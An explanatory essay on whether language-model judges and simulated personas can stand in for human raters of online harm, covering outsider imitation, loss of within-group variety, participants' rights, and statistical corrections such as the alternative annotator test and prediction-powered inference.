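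## Does predicting a harm rating reproduce the experience behind it?

Suppose a journalist opens a message in which the sender names her street and says somebody will be waiting there. She is frightened for the rest of the day. She keeps remembering a colleague who got similar messages before a stranger attacked him. For a month she takes a different route home, and she drops the story she was working on. When a researcher later asks her to rate the message's harm from 1 to 5, she chooses 4.

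The 4 was her judgment of the message when the researcher asked. Her fear probably raised the rating, but nobody could tell from a 4 that she had been afraid, changed her route, dropped a story or thought of her colleague.

This journalist is imaginary, but reactions like hers are common. UN News (2026) describes a survey of 641 people in 119 countries, covering women who work as journalists, activists and human rights defenders. To avoid abuse, 41% censored themselves on social media, and 19% did so in their work. According to UN Women's *‘The goal is silence’* (2026), nearly a quarter of the journalists and media workers said they had been diagnosed with anxiety or depression linked to online violence, and almost 13% with PTSD. Women who have suffered abuse may be more likely to answer such a survey, so the rates across these professions may be lower.

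People can also be upset by a threat they don't believe. In *Women's Early Experiences with Online Stranger Sexual Harassment*, one woman recalled a blackmail message from her teens: "I immediately knew it was a scam but it still made me feel uneasy". She might rate it low for credibility and high for distress. If she were asked only how harmful it was, she would have to decide which of the two to report.

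It also matters that most raters are not the target of the message they rate. In *Hate and harassment in academia*, a survey of Finnish university staff, respondents reacted more strongly to an imagined death threat against a close colleague than to one against a stranger in their field. A rater on a research site is nearly always judging a message aimed at a stranger.

### What a correct prediction would establish

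If a model predicted the journalist's rating of 4, and most of her other ratings too, a platform could use it to filter her messages. Its success would show that the text and the model's information about her are enough to predict her judgements, but not that fear or the memory of a colleague played any part in the prediction. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* calls the mistake of inferring this from accurate predictions "interpreting alignment as explanation".

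A model can predict ratings well without any description of the rater's experiences. The model in *Whose Judgments Count?* received the text of a comment, some toxicity scores, the rater's demographics and a list of numbers it had learned for each rater. Given one comment that a rater wanted removed and one that a rater wanted to keep, it scored the first higher about 84% of the time, compared with 74% for a model that used only the text. The list may reflect some effects of a rater's past, but only those that affected earlier ratings.

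Ratings can still be evidence about feelings if the two are correlated. Let *a* be the correlation between a model's predictions and people's ratings, and *b* the correlation between those ratings and people's fear. The correlation between the model's predictions and fear must then lie between

*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) and *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.5 (both invented), the model's correlation with fear could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.83. A model that predicts ratings very well could therefore predict fear quite well or hardly at all. Even if it predicted every rating perfectly, its correlation with fear would be 0.5, which accounts for a quarter of the variation in fear. To find out where a model falls in this range, researchers must also ask people about their fear.

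Interpreting a person's rating also requires an assumption. Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, imagine an alien that wanders into a laboratory and presses 2 on a seven-point preference scale. The researcher can't tell whether the alien pressed it because of a preference. With a human participant, the researcher assumes that anyone in the same position would experience something similar, and there is much less reason to assume this about a model. But if researchers have checked the model's predictions against the journalist's ratings, a predicted 4 is indirect evidence about her, within the limits above, even if it doesn't express any experience of the model's own.

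### Reported emotions

Some studies have compared the emotions that models and people report, though none of those described here asked people who had received threats. Models come closest to people on average reactions to simple material. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of words and pictures from five models, including GPT-4o, with existing human ratings. On a set of English words, GPT-4o's average ratings of happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93. The correlation was lower (0.79) for arousal, meaning how calm or stirred up an item makes someone feel. The models' ratings also varied less than people's on every scale. The word and picture collections are public and well known, so some of the human ratings may have been in the models' training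 data.

Models seem to link emotion to action more tightly than people do. In *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), one player divided 30 points with another, and an observer could pay to wipe out the divider's earnings. Observers rated their feelings from −100 to 100. After unfair divisions, the four models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, reported feelings 19 to 48 points more negative than people's. The correlation between negative feeling and punishment, after accounting for the price of punishing, was 0.73 for o3-mini and 0.19 for people, although it was only 0.10 for GPT-3.5. People often felt bad and did nothing, or punished without much feeling. If o3-mini rated threats this way, we would learn little from its reported fear that we couldn't learn from its harm rating, whereas a person's reported fear might add a lot.

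Asking people in the game to report their emotions made them punish more often, so asking about fear could change the harm ratings that follow.

*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) also found less variety in models' responses than in people's. Adding anger to a situation consistently made models judge an action less acceptable. Among human annotators, the effect ranged from a 1.1-point drop in acceptability to a 0.6-point rise.

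Results for particular groups are mixed. *Modeling Event-Conditioned Emotional Expression Response with LLM Agents* (Marigliano, Carragher and Carley, 2026) had GPT-4o mini play 537 Americans and Canadians reacting to two news events, and compared the resulting posts with Facebook reactions. The personas reproduced some trends, such as less anger among older people after the US Supreme Court ended the national right to abortion, but they expressed too little anger overall. On Facebook, right-leaning users showed less anger and clicked "Haha" more often, while right-leaning personas mostly expressed less emotion. The researchers also gave the personas emotional cues that depended on their opinion of the event, which partly built in the political differences. Facebook reactions are an imperfect standard, since people can click "Sorry" without feeling sad.

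*Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) found that all but one of the models tested reversed a cultural difference seen in human participants. Latin American participants expressed emotions that connect people, such as guilt, more strongly than European Americans did, but in these models the European American persona expressed them more strongly.

Agreement scores can't show whether a model feels anything when it reports an emotion, because they measure only how closely answers match. A model's statements about itself are weak evidence too. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested eight open models and found that the models' ratings of their own happiness, interest and similar states only weakly tracked the internal activity associated with those states, and that asking for the ratings changed that activity.

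### Imitating a group from the outside

Much of what models learn about a group may come from outsiders, which is one reason to doubt that they can describe the group's experience. Online text rarely identifies its author's race, gender or disability, and when a text mentions a blind person, for example, a sighted person may well have written it. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) argues that a model asked to speak as a blind person may therefore answer the way a sighted person imagines a blind person would.

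In 2023, researchers tested whether language models answering as a member of an identity group resemble actual members more than outsiders imagining how a member would answer. They used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models, and recruited 3,200 people in the United States. The study covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. For each identity, some people answered as themselves, and others from outside the group answered as they imagined a member would. The models also answered as members, 100 times per question. The researchers then compared the models' answers with both sets of human answers, using six measures of wording and meaning.

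The first question asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society. Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. These results are not independent, because all six measures used the same answers. On political questions, the models again resembled outsiders in more than half of the comparisons for non-binary people and people with impaired vision, and also for women and Generation Z. In one answer about immigration, a model given the persona of someone with impaired vision wrote that it might "not be able to visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border".

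The result was different when people of different races explained whether three messages were toxic. Wang and colleagues found no sign that models imitated outsiders on this task, because identity made little difference to either the people's answers or the models'. Three messages are too few to rule the problem out, and later tests found that personas exaggerated some groups' reactions to offensive comments. But Wang and colleagues' study gives strong evidence that models imitate outsiders when describing a group's experience, and no evidence that they do so when rating harm. A model could match a group's ratings and still give an outsider's account of the reasons for them.

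Using names common in a group, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man" often brought the models closer to what Black participants wrote. It didn't fully solve the problem, and Giorgi and colleagues had little success using names to reproduce differences in toxicity ratings.

Defenders of simulation can reply that human raters misjudge other people too. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) provides some support. They asked 123 social media users which emotions their own posts expressed, then had other people and five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, label the emotions in the same 729 posts.

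| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People of the author's age group, gender and race** | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| **People who differed on at least two of these** | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| **Models** | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The models did better than even people who resembled the author, mainly because they missed fewer emotions, though these people did as well or better on grief and sadness. The models' overall advantage is a good reason to prefer a model to an outsider's guess, but not to the author's own report, which was the standard that both failed to match. In a harm survey, members of a group usually report their own reactions rather than guess someone else's.

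Outside observers' labels are also poor training data for predicting what someone feels. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested models trained on observers' labels against speakers' reports of their own emotions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored about 0.3 for how pleasant the emotion was and about zero for how activated the speakers felt. Agreement on pleasantness rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when the subject mattered personally to the speaker. A threat matters a great deal to its target, so a model might correctly predict that the journalist feels bad but not how agitated she is.

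### Flattening differences within a group

Wang and colleagues also found that all four models made groups look too uniform, giving less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted each set of 100 answers into five categories, the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically fell into only three. Asked what it is like to be non-binary, the models kept describing people who ignore their pronouns. One human participant, by contrast, called the subject "a bit complicated" and used both "he" and "they". Increasing the randomness of GPT-4's output made the wording more unusual, but the text became incoherent before the answers were as varied in meaning as people's.

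The researchers blame a training method that rewards likely text, and expect newer models trained the same way to have the same problem. This explanation is doubtful. Suppose 60% of a group would mention pronouns and 40% would mention something else. If a model gives the first answer a probability of *q*, its average penalty in training is

−0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*)

The penalty is lowest, at about 0.67, when *q* is 0.6, and rises to 0.98 when *q* is 0.9. This training therefore discourages flattening, at least when the model can tell which group is speaking. Instruction tuning is a more likely cause of flattening, since it concentrated models' offensiveness ratings on one or two points in tests by Occhipinti and colleagues. If so, developers may be able to reduce it.

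Estimating an average doesn't require lived experience, as defenders of simulation usually point out, and Amin and colleagues showed that a model's estimate of a group's view can be more accurate than a few members' labels. But an average leaves out the variety within a group. If 100 simulated non-binary people all describe problems with pronouns, a company will never hear about the different problems that 40% of real non-binary people would have raised. An average based on outsiders' views can also be wrong, however many answers go into it.

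### The right to take part

A third objection would apply even if models were perfectly accurate. Agnew and colleagues reviewed 16 papers and products that proposed or tested replacing human participants with models. The most common motive was speed (14 of the 16), followed by lower costs and more diverse data (eight each) and protecting participants from harm (six). Agnew and colleagues argue that, besides supplying data, participation should make developers respond to people's interests and give those people some power over the result. Participants can refuse to answer, withdraw their data or object to the whole project, but when models replace them, the developer makes those decisions.

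Ordinary annotation also gives people little power. A rater who earns 12.5 cents for choosing a number has no say in what the company does with it. Replacing that rater with a model therefore loses less participation than Agnew and colleagues' argument might suggest, and they recognise that being present is not the same as having influence. But it still loses something. Moderators in Kenya took Meta to court and told reporters about their working conditions, which a model would not have done.

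Supporters of simulation may argue that the realistic alternative is often no data from the group at all. This is sometimes true, but cost alone is a weak reason not to recruit people. At the wages assumed earlier, finding 50 members of a group that makes up 1% of a recruitment site and collecting 100 ratings from each would cost less than $2,000. The argument is stronger when the group is very hard to reach or when the material could harm its members, as it might people with eating disorders. Wang and colleagues accept that simulation may be reasonable in such cases, preferably as a supplement to human participants.

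A lack of ratings doesn't justify leaving people out of the decisions. A company can ask people with eating disorders what its chatbot should refuse to say, and who should check the simulations, without showing them dangerous replies. Agnew and colleagues recommend involving participants from the start and letting them check whether the simulated answers represent their concerns. Some people may prefer to have a model read abusive content for them, but the company would have to ask them first.

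## When can model labels replace human labels in a study?

A researcher usually needs an overall result, such as the share of posts on a site that are harmful, or whether one chatbot gives more harmful answers than another. This is less demanding than a moderator's task of labeling each post correctly, because wrong labels barely affect an overall result if the errors cancel out. But a model's errors are often in the same direction, which biases the result.

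### How an accurate judge can give a false result

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether harmful posts are more common in one dialect than in another. In fact, 10% of posts are harmful in both. A model judge catches 90% of the harmful posts in each dialect, but it wrongly flags 2% of the safe posts in dialect A and 8% in dialect B, where it mistakes some slang for insults. It therefore flags

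- dialect A: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 10.8% of posts
- dialect B: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.08 = 16.2% of posts

With 5,000 posts in each dialect, a gap this large would arise by chance far less than once in a million times. So the researcher would report a difference that doesn't exist, even though the judge labelled 94.5% of the posts correctly. Labelling more posts would only make the false result look more certain.

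A model judge can also rank two systems in the wrong order. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had model judges mark exam answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In mathematics, the models' true accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points, but the raw marks from one judge, Mistral Large, put the weaker model 4.6 points ahead. In biology, Mistral Large could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, though it did somewhat better with Qwen's. Researchers sometimes measure a judge's errors on one system's answers and use them to correct the scores of both. In biology, this correction gave strong but false evidence that the weaker model was better.

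Overall agreement with human labels does not show whether a model's labels will give an accurate estimate of an effect. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes a reanalysis of an education experiment in which different models scored the texts. The teaching programme had a positive effect according to every model's scores, but the size of the effect varied substantially between models. A model's correlation with human scores did not reliably predict the size or direction of the error in its estimate.

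### Testing 2,361 hypotheses

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, three of them on hate speech, and had 18 models label the texts using at least five prompts per task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two sets of texts. One hypothesis was that tweets containing the word "Trump" are more likely to present content moderation as a problem.

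The researchers tested each hypothesis with human labels and again with each set of model labels. They counted an error if the model labels showed a statistically significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction.

| Error | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Found a difference where human labels showed none** | 26% | 26% | 8% |
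| **Missed a difference** | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| **Reversed a difference** | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| **Overall error rate** | 31% | 50% | 53% |

The overall error rate gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels. GPT-4o had the lowest rate of the 18 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may do better, but increasing model size brought diminishing returns. The error rate of Llama 3.1 fell only from 37% with 8 billion parameters to 32% with 70 billion.

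Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. If a result just reaches significance with human labels and just misses it with model labels, it counts as an error in the study, even though the two estimates may be almost the same. Error rates came close to 70% for such borderline results. But the models also missed or reversed some strong effects, and high accuracy didn't prevent errors. On one task, a model and prompt with an F1 of 0.93 led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Errors were also no rarer on tasks where human raters agreed more.

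A dishonest researcher can often get a desired result by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. Where human labels did show a difference, the researcher could find a combination that hid it in 98% of cases and one that reversed it in 68%. Even with only the seven best models, the researcher could produce a false difference for about 70% of the hypotheses that had none.

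Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels. The simplest, analysing 100 human labels and ignoring the model, reduced false differences to around 10%, compared with 30% to 38% when the researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall error rate was about 20%, lower on average than for any method that used a model. Most of the remaining errors were probably missed differences, since even 1,000 labels may not reveal a small one. Using human labels to pick the best model for each task improved results by only about 4 percentage points over always using GPT-4o.

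The researchers recommend registering the models and prompts before a study starts and reporting every combination tried. However, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) warns that anyone can run a released model repeatedly before registering a plan. It proposes registering the analysis for the next model, which the researcher can't try yet.

### The alternative annotator test

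Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a way to decide whether a model is good enough to replace a rater. It compares the model with individual people instead of requiring a fixed score, and works as follows for harm labels:

1. At least three people and the model label the same random sample of posts. Between 50 and 100 posts are usually enough.
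2. The researchers set aside one rater, Ana for example. For each post, they check whether Ana's label or the model's matches more of the other raters' labels.
3. They count the posts on which the model did at least as well as Ana, and those on which Ana did at least as well as the model. Ties count for both. Suppose the totals are 85 and 80 out of 100.
4. Because a model is cheaper, they subtract an allowance from Ana's score. Calderon and colleagues suggest 10 points for crowdworkers, 15 for trained raters and 20 for experts. If Ana is a crowdworker, her score falls to 70, and a statistical test checks whether the model's lead of 15 points could be due to chance. Here that is unlikely (p ≈ 0.006).
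5. They repeat this for every rater and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them with at least one type of prompt, but the results depended on what the model had to judge. In a dataset about emotional support for queer teenagers, every model passed when judging whether a chatbot's reply was sensitive, but none passed on four of the other nine qualities.

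The test is harder to interpret when raters sincerely disagree. A model that always gives the majority label gets the best possible score, so a judge can pass without reflecting any minority view. Disagreement also makes the comparisons noisier, so a good judge can fail. Careless raters, however, are easier to beat. Calderon and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how well the raters agree and, if agreement is low, using more posts and an allowance of no more than 10 points. For hate speech, they suggest giving extra weight to posts that a single rater flags, or to raters from minority groups. The choice of weights can determine whether the model passes.

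A judge may pass the test even if it misses every rare label. If 95% of posts are safe, a judge that labels them all safe will tie with the raters on most posts. Researchers can prevent this by weighting each post by the inverse of how common its majority label is, so that a harmful post in this example would count 19 times as much as a safe one.

The test also requires the same people to label many of the same posts, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label and measures how much agreement changes. By default, a model passes if disagreement, defined as 1 minus Krippendorff's alpha, rises by no more than 10%. The researchers tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt that asked for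 reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations. Counting each model's best result from up to five prompting methods raised this to 95. No model passed on the Measuring Hate Speech dataset.

Passing the test supports using the model as another rater, but it doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion. Baumann and colleagues found that models could pass the original test and still give misleading results. In the dialect example, the judge might easily pass the test when the sample is mixed because it makes few mistakes overall, even though those mistakes are concentrated in dialect B.

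### Correcting a model's average

Prediction-powered inference estimates the model's error from a random sample of human labels and subtracts it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed that this gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about how the model works. For a share of harmful posts, the estimate is

corrected share = judge's share in the large set + (people's share in the sample − judge's share in the sample)

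Suppose a judge marks 12% of 10,000 posts as harmful. In a random sample of 500 more posts from the same source, people mark 15% and the judge marks 12%. The corrected share is 12% + (15% − 12%) = 15%. Without the correction, the judge's 10,000 labels would give a narrow 95% confidence interval of about 11.4% to 12.6%, which excludes the better estimate of 15%.

To find the standard error of the corrected share, we also need to know how often people and the judge disagree about individual posts. Suppose people alone mark 6% of the sample as harmful and the judge alone marks 3%, so they disagree on 9%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the variance, which we can write as

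variance = *j*(1 − *j*)/*N* + (*d* − *b*²)/*n*

where *j* is the judge's share, *N* is the number of posts in the large set, *d* is the rate of disagreement, *b* is the difference between the two shares in the sample, and *n* is the size of the sample. This gives

0.12 × 0.88/10,000 + (0.09 − 0.03²)/500 ≈ 0.00019

The square root is about 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points. With only the 500 human labels, the standard error would be √(0.15 × 0.85/500), or 1.6 points. The judge's labels give a modest improvement, equivalent to about 175 extra human labels, which would cost $22 at 12.5 cents each.

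The table shows what would help more, changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Standard error | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1.4 points | 675 |
| **Judge labels 1,000,000 posts instead of 10,000** | 1.3 points | 715 |
| **People label 1,000 posts instead of 500** | 1.0 points | 1,280 |
| **Disagreement falls from 9% to 4%** | 0.9 points | 1,440 |

Labelling more posts with the same judge barely reduces the uncertainty, because nearly all of it comes from estimating the judge's errors. Using a judge that agrees with people more often would reduce it a lot, even if that judge still underestimated the total by 3 points. But if the judge disagreed with people on 21% of posts, the standard error would be 2.1 points, and the researcher would get a more precise estimate from the human labels alone.

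Researchers can avoid this loss by multiplying the judge's labels by a weight between 0 and 1. With a weight of 0, the formula uses only human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased and that a well-chosen one makes it at least as precise as an estimate from human labels alone. In the example, the best weight is about 0.65 and lowers the standard error to 1.3 points.

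This seems to conflict with the results of Baumann and colleagues, who tested two related corrections. The corrections reduced false differences, in some cases to the intended 5%, but missed many more real differences than uncorrected labels did. Human labels alone did better on average. One possible reason is that researchers have to estimate the best weight from the same few human labels. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) also reports that one of these corrections gives valid results but can reduce precision, and proposes combining several models to narrow the intervals.

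Comparing chatbots requires more human labels because the judge's error rates can differ between them. If two chatbots each had a sample of 500 and a standard error of 1.4 points, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.9 points. Fiedler suggests first checking whether the judge's error rates are the same for both chatbots, but that check also requires human labels for each.

### Sending uncertain items to people

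Correcting the average doesn't fix any individual label. When individual labels matter, a company can have people check the posts where the judge's confidence is lowest. Suppose a judge mislabels 30% of the 1,000 posts where its confidence is low and 4% of the 9,000 where it is high. If people check the low-confidence posts without making mistakes, they will correct 300 errors for about $125, and the total error rate will fall from 6.6% to 3.6%.

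The other 360 errors remain because nobody checks the judge's confident verdicts. If the judge fails to detect a new slur, for example, a person may never see the posts containing it. Checking a random sample of confident verdicts can reveal such problems, but only if the sample is large enough. If 1% of the posts with confident verdicts contain the slur, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of including none of them.

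Researchers who want to estimate an average face another difficulty, because the uncertain posts are not a random sample. The model's errors on them may be very different from its errors elsewhere, so a simple correction based only on those posts could be badly wrong. To correct the average, researchers have to give every post some chance of being labeled by a person, record that chance and weight the human labels accordingly. Baumann and colleagues tried choosing posts by the model's stated confidence and by a prediction of its errors, but neither made much difference compared with choosing at random.

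### Whose labels are in the sample?

A correction moves the model's average towards the views of the people who supplied the labels. Suppose 400 of the 500 human labels come from group A, which finds 10% of posts harmful, and 100 come from group B, which finds 35% harmful. The combined figure is 15%, which matches neither group's rate. The standard error for group B alone would be nearly 5 points, and reducing it to 1.6 points would take about 890 labels from that group.

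Omar and colleagues found a similar problem in DICES, the dataset of chatbot conversations with over 100 raters. Gemma 3 12B, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 passed their test when the human labels came from all the raters. The researchers then repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. Only Gemma passed in every group, and the other three models failed among Latinx raters. These failures don't prove that the models misjudge the group's views, since noisy data can also cause a failure. But they do mean that passing with all raters combined is not evidence that a model can replace Latinx raters.

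Researchers can also correct personas and group predictions in this way, because prediction-powered inference works with any source of predictions. For example, a model could predict how women would judge 10,000 posts, and researchers could correct the average using a random sample of those posts labelled by women. The correction would remove any bias that a stereotype introduced into the average, and a suitable weight on the predictions would limit any loss of precision. This works only if enough members of the group label the sample. In tests by Amin and colleagues, models' errors tended to grow for narrower groups, so correction may matter most for the groups that are hardest to recruit.
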